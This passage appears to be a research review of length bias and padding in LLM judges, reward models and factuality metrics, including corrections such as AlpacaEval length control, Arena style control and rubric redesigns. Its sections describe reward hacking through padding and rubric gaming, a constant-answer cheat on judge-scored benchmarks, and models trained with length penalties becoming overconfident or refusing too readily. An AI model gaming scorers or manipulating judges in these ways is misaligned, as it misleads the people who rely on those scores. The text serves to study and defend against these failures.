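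Adjusted win rates also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers. The rank correlation across 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena's ranking had no length control at the time, so this suggests that the judge favoured long answers more than people did. The evidence is modest, since the difference between the correlations had a p-value of 0.07.

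Later in 2024, *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* showed that prompting could still change the adjusted rate. One model's rate ranged from 23% to 29% when only the requested length changed.

The adjustment also created a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. Almost all of the system's losses then came from short answers, so the regression attributed the losses to length. The system's raw win rate was 3.7%, but its adjusted rate was 25.9%. They reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2% by discouraging large values of φ, still more than three times the raw rate.

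They also tried dividing the win rate by a function of the length difference. The truncation trick then gained 3.6 points instead of 8.5, but the variation between concise and detailed prompts was 15%.

### Style control and today's leaderboards

Chatbot Arena adopted a similar correction a few months later. Its usual ranking gives each model a strength β and estimates the strengths from people's votes. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the research group that ran the site added terms for style:

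P(A beats B) = logistic(β_A − β_B + γz)

z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B).

Dividing the difference in length by the combined length makes it proportional, so a gap of 20 tokens gives z = 0.33 when the answers have 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 when they have 520 and 500. LMSYS rescaled z before fitting the regression, and added three similar terms for headers, bold text and lists. The resulting model strengths are the style-controlled scores.

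Length mattered far more than formatting. Its coefficient was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the rescaling gives z a standard deviation of 1, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other would win 56% of votes when the two models are equally strong. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, probably because answers with lists tend to be longer.

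The correction moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. People cast these votes, so the length coefficient describes human preferences, not a flaw in a program. Whether to remove the effect of length depends on what the ranking is for. Someone choosing a chatbot that people will enjoy may want the uncorrected ranking.

Evaluators still use controls of this kind. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, still publishes a style-controlled text ranking. When the user andreferretti reported in *Text style control is out of sync* that a 2026 model was missing from the table, an Arena staff member updated it. Scale AI's leaderboard, described in its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), controls for length, formatting and loading time. Researchers also still use the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate, as Lamparth and colleagues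 did in 2026.

The list of corrections keeps growing. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added corrections for emoji and emotional tone, and rankings moved again, with Grok-3 falling and Claude 3.7 rising. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site added two more terms in May 2026, one for a preference for the answer on the left and one for the advantage a model gets when a model from the same company wrote the earlier part of the conversation. Someone has to notice each bias and find a way to measure it before adding a term, and none of these terms measures whether a sentence adds information.

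### A short suffix keeps its gain

AlpacaEval's formula shows why a length control barely affects a short empty sentence. Suppose a model's answers are as long as the baseline's, φ is 1 and σ is 200 words. Adding three words to every answer raises its win rate from 50% to 55%, an increase of 0.20 in log-odds. The length term for three extra words is

tanh(3/200) = 0.015.

Setting that term to zero leaves an increase of about 0.19, so the adjusted win rate is 54.6%. The control removes less than a tenth of the gain.

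The rest of the gain ends up in the model term. If the suffix helps equally on every instruction, its effect looks exactly like that of a better model, so the adjusted win rate counts it as quality. Neither Dubois and colleagues nor LMSYS tested short empty suffixes, so this conclusion comes from the formula, not an experiment. But it doesn't depend much on the invented numbers, because three words are a tiny fraction of the usual difference in length between two chatbot answers.

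The control subtracts more for longer padding, but it doesn't account for content. With the same φ and σ, it takes 0.76 off the log-odds for 200 extra words, whether they are filler or a careful explanation. Filler still produces a net gain if it raises the judge's preference more than ordinary text of the same length does. A length control would also treat Ramprasad and Wallace's platitude and hedge alike, although they moved MiniCheck's scores in opposite directions.

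### When the longer answer is better

A length control can also penalize good answers for being long. If longer answers are usually better, even an accurate judge with no length bias will usually pick them. A regression of the verdicts on length alone would then estimate a positive effect of length, and removing that effect would lower the scores of long answers that deserved to win.

LMSYS acknowledge that anything that makes answers both longer and better will distort their estimate of length's effect, because their data come from ordinary votes. Their example is a reasoning question, where writing out the steps lengthens the answer and may also improve it. They planned randomised trials to measure the effect of length directly.

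Some newer reward models already overcorrect for length bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them on primary-school maths problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote a correct and a wrong answer to each problem, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively, then expanded the correct answers to an average of 477 words. A reward model with no length bias should score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often, whether or not the correct answer has been expanded.

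The oldest of the five models, based on the DeBERTa network, picked the correct answer no more often than chance when that answer was concise, but far more often when it was wordy. Several of the newer models, however, too often scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had trained them on data chosen to remove the preference for long answers.

The expanded answers in this test are mostly padding, so scoring them below the concise correct answers is reasonable, but scoring them below wrong answers is a mistake. Some of the expansions may have introduced errors, which would make part of the penalty fair.

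### A constant answer that gained from the control

A length control can fail to penalize text that doesn't answer the question at all. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted a "model" to AlpacaEval that returned the same irrelevant text for all 805 instructions. It had a raw win rate of 76.9% and a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%, compared with 51.3% and 57.5% for the best verified real model at the time.

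The length correction raised the score of a worthless answer by almost ten points because the answer was short. The formula estimates how the text would have scored at the baseline's length, so it compensates for shortness. BLEU's brevity penalty would have lowered the score instead.

Zheng and colleagues wrote the text to confuse the judge, so it is closer to a hidden instruction than to padding. They also tried constant answers containing only self-praise, such as claims of being accurate, relevant and complete. These answers got win rates below 1% from the judge, a version of GPT-4. This agrees with Ramprasad and Wallace's finding that self-assertions were mostly ineffective against a prompted GPT-4 model.

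Similar constant texts scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, two other benchmarks with LLM judges, so the attack didn't depend on AlpacaEval's length control, although that control made the result look better. A high adjusted win rate shows that the judge preferred the answers after a correction for length, but it isn't evidence that anyone has checked what the answers say.

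### Penalising length during training

Because answers often grow during training against a reward model, developers sometimes subtract a charge for length from the reward:

new reward = reward − λ × (number of tokens) / 100.

Lamparth and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model. They trained it with λ at 0, 4 and 8, using four random seeds for each value. At λ = 8, cutting an answer from 204 to 170 tokens adds 2.7 points to the reward.

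They then checked several abilities that the penalty wasn't meant to affect. TriviaQA asks general-knowledge questions that the model answers in its own words, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test. Stated confidence is the probability the model gives that its own TriviaQA answer is right.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
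| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The length penalty shortened answers as intended. But at its highest setting, TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 percentage points while stated confidence rose by 4, so the gap between them grew from 0.24 to 0.43. Confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Training without the penalty produced none of these changes, so the penalty seems to have caused them.

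Lamparth and colleagues call this "reward bias substitution". They attribute it to reward models having several biases, so that blocking one leaves training free to exploit another. Reward models tend to give hedged answers lower scores. Phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" also add length, so a length penalty further trains the model to drop them.

Fein and colleagues provide evidence for the first part of this explanation. They put a hedge before some answers and found that all five reward models scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. When the hedge was on the correct answer, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

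The explanation fits the rise in confidence better than the loss of accuracy, because dropping "I think" from an answer doesn't make it wrong. The penalty may have harmed accuracy in some other way. Lamparth and colleagues did not check whether the trained model relied more on confident wording to earn its reward, or whether it refused to answer more often.

The experiment is also small. It used one 3-billion-parameter model, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and one LLM judge graded the TriviaQA answers. The 95% interval for the accuracy of 0.41 runs from 0.29 to 0.52, so the true loss could be much smaller than 15 points. At λ = 4, the changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

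Other evidence suggests that the side effects vary. Lamparth and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that used the same kind of penalty on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Judged quality still fell late in training, and the models began refusing requests too readily. The researchers gave only examples of these refusals and did not compare them with a run without the penalty.

Flattery is another possible side effect of penalising length. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses by eight language models to Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, so a length penalty could reward siding with the user. In the training experiment, however, the model did not become significantly more or less likely to give in when a user challenged its answer.

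### Why a fixed test set can miss the damage

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of existing answers. They might confirm, for example, that its scores no longer rise with length and that it still prefers the better answer in each pair. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such checks can't show whether a bias is gone or has been replaced by another.

They sort the possible outcomes by what happens after someone trains a model on the corrected reward.

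| Quality of the trained model | No other bias changes | Another bias changes |
|---|---|---|
| Improves | Success | Improvement with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No useful effect | Substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The proof constructs four cases that differ only in the model at the start of training. The reward model, correction and test answers are the same, so every score on the test set is identical, even one that uses each answer's true quality. But after training, one case is a success, one an improvement with a side effect, one a substitution and one an overcorrection.

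This can happen because training leads a model to write new answers, and the model's starting habits affect what those answers look like. A model that hedges constantly can shorten its answers by dropping the hedges, while one that never hedges has to drop something else, perhaps an explanation. The test answers are the same in both cases, so no score on them can reveal the difference.

Tests that only compare rankings also miss changes in the size of the differences between rewards. A correction can shrink all these differences without changing which answer comes first. Halving them has the same effect on training as doubling the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so the trained model turns out differently even though the ranking test gives the same result.

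The theorem shows that a fixed test set can fail in this way, not that it usually does. Test scores still contain useful information. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study of ten reward models in which accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test set, had a rank correlation of 0.61 with how well training turned out.

A second theorem shows how to tell the outcomes apart by comparing the true quality and every other bias of interest in models trained with and without the correction. This is of limited help because those same measurements define the outcomes. True quality is still hard to measure, and a bias that nobody thought to include could still have grown. Lamparth and colleagues accept that unmeasured biases are a limit and recommend claiming only that no substitution occurred among the biases measured.

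By this standard, none of the 30 published mitigation works that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reports enough to certify success. In five of them, quality fell in at least one reported setting, though for two of the five that result comes from the survey's own retests. Twelve others report that quality improved after training, but not whether other biases changed. The remaining thirteen don't measure quality after training. None of the 30 measures confidence in the trained model.

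The 30 methods may still work, because the standard is strict enough that a good method would fail it if its developers had measured only length and quality. Length-controlled AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena partly avoid the problem because they score answers from the finished model. But they don't report changes in confidence or flattery, so they could miss a substitution too.

### Subtracting a length curve

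Developers can also correct a reward model after they have trained it. One method, which Huang and colleagues published in 2025, fits a smooth curve through a plot of reward against length and subtracts it:

corrected reward = reward − curve(length).

Lamparth and colleagues retested this method on five reward models. They had each model score 64 answers to the same prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. On AlpacaEval prompts, the correction reduced the average size of the overall correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037.

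The overall correlation mixes answers to different prompts, but choosing the best answer means comparing answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. For one reward model it went from +0.088 to −0.228, so the model went from mildly favoring long answers to more strongly favoring short ones.

Suppose, for example, that answers about history average 300 words and a reward of 8, while answers about arithmetic average 100 words and a reward of 4. A straight line through these two points rises by 2 for every 100 words. If two history answers of 250 and 350 words both score 8, a length correction that subtracts this line puts the shorter one 2 points ahead.

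The correction had little practical effect. Answers chosen with it had length-controlled win rates of 48.2% to 51.2% against answers chosen without it. On maths problems, one reward model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%, while the others changed by less than a percentage point. Lamparth and colleagues used the method's standard setting for every reward model. Tuning it separately for each one might have given better results.

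### Removing length from inside the reward model

Fein and colleagues' correction works on the reward model's internal activity instead of its final score. Just before a reward model produces a score, it represents the question and answer as a long list of numbers, h. Fein and colleagues collect these lists for wordy and concise versions of the same correct answers. They subtract the average for the concise versions from the average for the wordy ones, which gives a direction p associated with wordiness. They scale p to length 1, then remove that component from every new answer:

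h′ = h − (p · h) p.

The reward model then calculates its score from h′ as usual. This method, called a linear probe, needs little labelled data and no retraining of the reward model. Unlike a fixed penalty, it can correct a bias either for or against long answers. On RewardBench 2, it cut the rank correlation between length and reward in the DeBERTa model from 0.611 to 0.067. In one of the newer models, which had scored long answers too low, the correlation rose from 0.267 to 0.305.

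The probe did better than the subtracted curve when choosing among 64 answers. On AlpacaEval prompts, it reduced the average within-prompt correlation from 0.10 to 0.04 and improved the length-controlled win rate for four of the five reward models. For the fifth, the win rate was 46.2%, worse than with the subtracted curve. Average accuracy on maths problems rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but essentially all of that gain came from the old DeBERTa model.

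Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues count this as no significant loss, but their five-point margin is generous, since the top five reward models on that leaderboard are only about five points apart. Fein and Lamparth co-wrote both papers, so the comparison with the subtracted curve isn't independent.

A probe removes only what a single direction captures. It worked fairly well for length and hedging, but not for sycophancy. When Fein and colleagues tried to stop reward models from favouring answers that agreed with users who were wrong, the models also became less favourable to answers that agreed with users who were right. Fein and colleagues also needed a new length probe for the AlpacaEval prompts, because the one built from maths answers didn't suit open-ended questions.

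The length probe comes closer to addressing empty text than a word count does, because the wordy answers used to build it mostly restate the concise ones. But those answers are also almost three times as long, so the probe's direction mixes wordiness with length. Fein and colleagues did not test it on a short suffix such as "The document discusses". A probe for empty suffixes would need pairs of texts of equal length, one ending with a useful sentence and the other with an empty one.

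## What else makes a scorer hard to pad?

Padding stops working when an added sentence can't make up for an error elsewhere in the text, or when the scorer gives that sentence no credit. Developers can change the rule that combines the scores, skip sentences that make no claim, repair the rubric, or train the scorer on padded examples. Each of these changes has a drawback. For example, padding can't dilute a score that depends only on the worst sentence, but a checker that wrongly flags 2% of sound sentences would then reject 18% of sound ten-sentence texts.

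### Scoring a text by its worst sentence

*FIZZ* (2024) describes a factuality metric that splits a summary into atomic facts, short statements that each make one claim, and scores each fact against the source much as SummaC scores sentences. The summary's score is the lowest of these, so adding filler such as "The document discusses" can't raise it.

People may grade in a similar way. *Evaluating Factual Consistency of Texts with Semantic Role Labeling* (2023) examined news summaries on which human ratings and a metric disagreed. The raters tended to lower a summary's score drastically for a single mistake, while the metrics' scores mostly reflected the majority of the details. This observation comes from reading a number of examples by hand, so it is suggestive at best.

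The price is false alarms. If a checker wrongly flags a share f of sound sentences, and its mistakes are independent, it rejects

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

of all sound texts with n sentences. With f at 2%, that is 18% for ten sentences and 33% for twenty. To reject only 2% of sound ten-sentence texts, the checker could flag no more than 0.2% of sound sentences, and a threshold that lenient would let more real errors through. Splitting sentences into facts makes this worse because it increases n. In practice, a checker's mistakes probably cluster in difficult documents, which would bring the figures down.

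*FIZZ* reduces one source of false alarms. If no single source sentence supports a fact, the metric rechecks it against up to three neighbouring sentences together and keeps the highest score. Its scores still tend to be low. *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization* (2026) uses it to evaluate a method for choosing between candidate summaries. Ordinary summaries averaged 39.36 on one news dataset and 16.91 on another, and the method raised these to 52.44 and 27.79. The averages don't show how much of the shortfall is real error and how much is false alarm.

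A minimum also doesn't reflect the number of errors, so a summary with one bad sentence can score the same as one with nine, and a model in training may get almost no reward for fixing one of two equally bad mistakes. A harmonic mean, which gives low scores extra influence, would be a compromise. In Laban and colleagues' example, with sentence scores of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, the harmonic mean is 0.11. Adding another sentence at 0.99 raises it only to 0.14, while the plain average rises from 0.67 to 0.75.

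New metrics still use plain averages. *ReFEree* (2026) evaluates summaries of computer code by having a language model check each sentence on four criteria. A sentence gets a point for each criterion unless the model finds an inconsistency, and the score is the average over all sentences and criteria. An empty sentence has nothing inconsistent in it, so it should get all four points. If a three-sentence summary misses two of its twelve points, adding one empty sentence would raise its score from 0.83 to 0.88.

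### Leaving out or discounting empty sentences

A scorer can also keep the average but skip sentences that make no claim about the subject, so a sentence like "The document discusses..." doesn't affect the score. VeriScore works roughly this way, and CORE's filter also removes trivial and repeated claims.

Such a filter has to explicitly exclude a text's claims about its own quality, because a sentence like "The summary is consistent with the document" does make a claim. It also needs a rule for texts with no claims left. Leaving those texts out of a system's average would let the system avoid being scored on difficult documents by writing only filler, so they should either score 0 or be counted separately.

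Ramprasad and Wallace recommend "saliency-aware" scoring, which would give priority to the core content of a summary. They don't build it. One simple version would weight each sentence's score s by its importance w:

score = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

Suppose the PlayStation sentence, which scored 0.33, has a weight of 1, and the filler, which scored 0.93, has a weight of 0.05. The padded summary would then score 0.36 instead of 0.63, as long as the filler didn't change the other sentence's score.

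With importance weights, a serious error such as a wrong drug dose could also lower the score very little if it appeared in a minor sentence. Someone has to train a model to estimate importance, and writers could then game that model with phrases like "The most important finding is that". The score is still an average, so an important true sentence can make up for an important false one.

### Criteria that have to hold together

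Most rubric rewards are weighted sums, so an answer can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easy ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes ProRubric, in which a language model sorts each prompt's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a task, such as ruling out an emergency, investigating, and deciding on the next step. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in that group. Each group also has a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit regardless of what else the answer contains.

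An invented rubric for chest pain has six equally weighted criteria in two groups of three. An answer meets five of them but never tells the patient to go to hospital now. A weighted sum gives it 0.83, while grouping gives it 0.50.

The experiments used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, trained on medical prompts. In the table, appropriateness is the score on doctor-written criteria that were not used in training. Coverage is the score on the benchmark's own detailed rubrics.

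| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Making the answers shorter recovered almost none of the lost appropriateness, so length was not the main problem. Changing the aggregation recovered more than a third of it. But strict grouping may not be the reason, because having the judge read the whole list and give one overall score worked just as well. So did a version of ProRubric with partial credit for each group, at 36.3. In all these methods, no criterion earns points separately. On science questions, where the criteria ask for real derivations, the overall score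 and the plain grouping recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric.

ProRubric still leaves the model far below its starting point on appropriateness. It adds up the scores of the groups, so extra material still raises the total, and the model's answers averaged 9,800 characters after training, up from 3,000 before. Merging all the groups into one removes that incentive but weakens the training signal, because in about two thirds of the sets of answers, every answer then got the same reward. Training the model only to imitate example answers brought its appropriateness score to 66.3 but lowered its score on a medical exam by 5.7 points.

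*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also describes a way to find the fault before training. The method edits the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and measures how the reward changes. Under the weighted sum, naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9. A harmless paraphrase moved the reward by about 1 point, so the reward barely reflected the missing recommendation.

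### Changing which criteria count

*Rubric Dropout* keeps the weighted sum but removes a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step. It scores all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. A stock phrase that satisfies one general criterion, such as being well organised, then raises the reward only at steps where that criterion hasn't been removed.

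GPT-4o-mini supplied the training reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the stronger judge, graded the models' answers to separate test questions. The table shows the average score Claude gave late in training, between steps 400 and 600.

| Model size and subject | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
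| 4 billion, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The largest model's medical score was slightly lower with about 60% of the criteria dropped than with no dropout. The method adds almost no overhead. Each setting had only one run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

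Dropout mostly slows the decline. The largest model's science score peaked at 67.5 without dropout and 69.8 with half the criteria dropped, and both runs then got much worse. Stopping the first run at its peak would have given a better model than dropout produced late in training. Late in the science run without dropout, every answer reached the length limit, and the answers were largely repeated headers and placeholder lists. Answers from the models trained with dropout stayed more varied.

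Near-duplicate criteria make random removal less protective. If three criteria cover the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout removes similar criteria together, and it improved the stronger judge's score at every model size in both subjects.

Dropout is also limited mathematically, because on average it multiplies the push towards every answer by the same factor, which the training method then cancels out. It makes the reward for relying on one criterion noisier but doesn't remove it, so filler that helps with many different criteria at once should still be rewarded.

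### Credit for things the answer doesn't contain

Neither grouping nor dropout helps if the judge marks a criterion as met when nothing in the answer meets it. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) calls this "vacuous credit". In its example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule depends on the region. The rubric requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The answer only mentions that guidelines differ by region, but the judge still marks the criterion as met.

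In one test, GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 answers that had each earned credit for a criterion, removing everything the criterion required and leaving the generic statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave the credit 82.0% of the time, and GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements instead, GPT-4o-mini gave the credit 93.1% of the time and GPT-5.4-mini 95.0%. GPT-4o-mini therefore withdrew credit only 11 percentage points more often when the required content was removed than when the filler was. Some of the remaining credit may be deserved, if the edits left traces of the required content.

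In their repair, the judge gives each criterion three scores: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required information is present, and whether evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts. The rubric reward is also multiplied by (1 + Q)/2, where Q is the lowest of the answer's ratings for relevance, coherence and concision. A padded answer with a concision rating of 0.4 would lose at least 30% of its rubric reward. A separate small model also answers multiple-choice questions using only the answer's text, and empty sentences can't help it.

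On HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult medical conversations, Qwen3-4B's accuracy score was 10.56 with ordinary rubric training and 13.02 with the full method. Removing the evidence checks lowered the full method's score by 1.22 points. Freezing the rubric's wording and weights, which the method normally revises during training, lowered it by 3.17. Another training algorithm reached 13.28 without any of these additions. Fan and Yoon ran each setup only once, and these benchmark scores don't directly show how much vacuous credit the new reward removed.

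### Training on padded examples

Training a scorer like AlignScore on padded texts could make it harder to pad, but it isn't clear how to label those texts. Suppose the scorer averages over sentences and learns to give "The document discusses" a 0. Adding that phrase to a one-sentence summary that should score 0.9 would then lower its score to 0.45. This discourages padding, but it also penalizes legitimate linking sentences such as "Two points stand out". No fixed score is neutral for every text, because a sentence leaves the average unchanged only if it scores the same as the average of the rest of the text. It would be better to train on pairs, the same text with and without padding, and require the same score for both.

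It is also unclear whether the training would carry over to new phrases. Zhao and colleagues' retrained judge rejected kinds of near-empty answer that weren't in its training data. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether training a factuality metric on ten padding phrases would stop an eleventh from inflating scores.

A fair test would hold out whole kinds of padding from training. For example, a developer could train the scorer on content-free sentences and repetition, then test it on self-assertions and truisms. The training data should also include good summaries that contain the words "the document", so that the scorer can't succeed by rejecting every summary that uses them.

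Testing a scorer against a fixed list of padding phrases gives limited assurance. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) makes this point about hidden instructions. It trains a separate attacker model against each model it tests, with and without a defence, to write suffixes that work against that target. Each attacker gets the same number of attempts, about 19,200. The same approach would suit padding, with the attacker trained to raise the score.

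### An append test in five steps

Anyone who relies on a scorer can test it for padding.

1. Collect texts with known errors, along with a minimal correction of each. Add a set of sound texts.
2. Score five versions of each faulty text: the original, the suffix alone, the original with the suffix, the corrected text, and the original with a relevant, informative sentence of the same length as the suffix.
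3. Repeat this with several suffixes of different kinds, and keep some of them secret from the scorer's developers.
4. Subtract the original's score from the padded score for each text, then report the average difference with a 95% interval.
5. Search for new suffixes that raise the score, and measure the best ones on texts that the search didn't use.

The correction identifies scorers like QuestEval that hardly respond to facts, and the informative sentence controls for length. This design resembles the benchmarks Ramprasad and Wallace recommend, which pair each source with several edits of differing severity.

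The position of the padding may also matter. He et al. tested MAUVE, which compares a set of generated texts with human writing and by default uses GPT-2's representation of each text's last token. Replacing ten tokens with random ones at the start of each text lowered the score from 0.961 to 0.949, but replacing ten at the end lowered it to 0.005. A thorough test would therefore also insert the empty sentence at the beginning and in the middle.

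Suppose the test gives these invented results for 200 faulty summaries and one suffix.

| Version | Average score | Average change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.42 | – | – |
| Suffix alone | 0.71 | +0.29 | 0.25 to 0.33 |
| Original with suffix | 0.53 | +0.11 | 0.08 to 0.14 |
| Corrected text | 0.56 | +0.14 | 0.11 to 0.17 |
| Original with informative sentence | 0.46 | +0.04 | 0.01 to 0.07 |

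The interval is the average change plus or minus 1.96 × s/√n, where n is the number of texts and s is the standard deviation of the changes. For the padded texts, s is 0.20, which gives ±0.028.

The tester should decide what counts as failure before seeing the results. A reasonable rule is that the scorer fails if the whole interval for any suffix lies above a small tolerance, say 0.02, and passes only if every interval lies entirely below it. Any other result is inconclusive. This rule is stricter than Xu and colleagues' significance test, which a scorer can easily pass when the sample is small. The scorer should also fail if the suffix raises the score more than the informative sentence does, if the suffix alone scores higher than the corrected texts, or if corrections don't clearly raise the score. The invented scorer passes only the test on corrections.

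With 200 texts, a scorer couldn't pass even if the average change were zero, because the interval would reach 0.028. Bringing the interval's upper end below 0.02 would take at least 385 texts.

The tester should also count how many texts cross a cut-off. If padding moves 30 of the 200 faulty summaries above the cut-off and 5 below it, a filter lets in 25 more faulty summaries. The tester should average the scores of the sound summaries separately, because padding may lower them, and combining the two groups could hide the effect.

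The search in the last step could use a language model to revise the best suffix so far. With many attempts, a useless suffix can score well by luck. If someone tries 1,000 useless suffixes on the same 200 texts, and their results vary independently, the best will appear to gain almost 0.05. Measuring it again on new texts removes this false gain. A person also has to read the winning suffixes, since the search may find a hidden instruction or a sentence with real information.

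A pass means only that a limited search found no suffix that raises the score, so the report should state how many suffixes the search tried. Developers who plan to train a model against the scorer should also test the trained model's answers.

### The Judge Reliability Harness

Some of the software for such a test already exists. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source library from the research organisation RAND that creates tests for LLM judges. The library rewrites answers so that the correct verdict changes, then checks whether the judge's verdict changes too. It also paraphrases answers, alters their layout, makes them longer or shorter, and submits the same answer repeatedly. Users can review and correct the tests, and the library reports the results with their cost.

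The library tests the effect of length by adding explanation to an answer without changing its facts or intent. It has no test that appends empty sentences, so a user would have to add one. It reports how often the judge gives the expected score, which doesn't show whether longer answers score higher or lower.

Dev and colleagues tested four judges on four benchmarks. On student essays graded from 1 to 6, the judges gave the expected grade to an average of 42.5% of the lengthened essays. That rate was only 37.5% when they graded unchanged essays repeatedly, so much of the disagreement on lengthened essays may have nothing to do with length. An append test needs the same baseline, with each original scored at least twice.

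On the two benchmarks about harmful requests, where verdicts are mostly yes or no, the judges gave the expected verdict on 65.0% and 76.7% of lengthened answers. These results are preliminary. Most tests used ten samples, and a judge that gets seven right could have a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 90%.

### A second metric as an alarm

An easier precaution is to run a second scorer that works differently and look for texts to which the two give conflicting scores. ROUGE is unsuitable as the second scorer because adding a short suffix barely changes its score. If a 50-word summary scores 0.286 against a 50-word reference, adding three words that don't match the reference lowers the score only to 0.278.

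A specialised scorer is better paired with a prompted language model, since the empty suffixes raised AlignScore's scores and lowered ChatGPT-DA's. To save money, a developer could run the language model only on texts that the specialised scorer accepts. A single disagreement is weak evidence of padding, because good checkers often disagree about ordinary claims. If a system's average AlignScore keeps rising while its average score from the language model stays level, the system is worth checking for padding.

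*Rubric Dropout* uses a similar alarm during training: the stronger judge grades test answers every 20 steps. In the largest medical run without dropout, the stronger judge's score peaked around step 240 while the training judge's kept rising, and the gap grew from 29 to 44 points. The stronger judge costs about 20 times as much, which is affordable for occasional checks but not for grading every training answer.

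A prompted model can also wrongly flag a summary when the source contradicts what the model learned in training. Ramprasad and Wallace tested this with Wikipedia articles altered to support false claims. GPT-4o-mini scored an unsupported but true summary above a supported one in 3.1% of cases, and made the corresponding mistake in 0.2% of cases with unaltered articles. A prompted model could therefore flag a faithful summary of surprising news even if it contains no padding.
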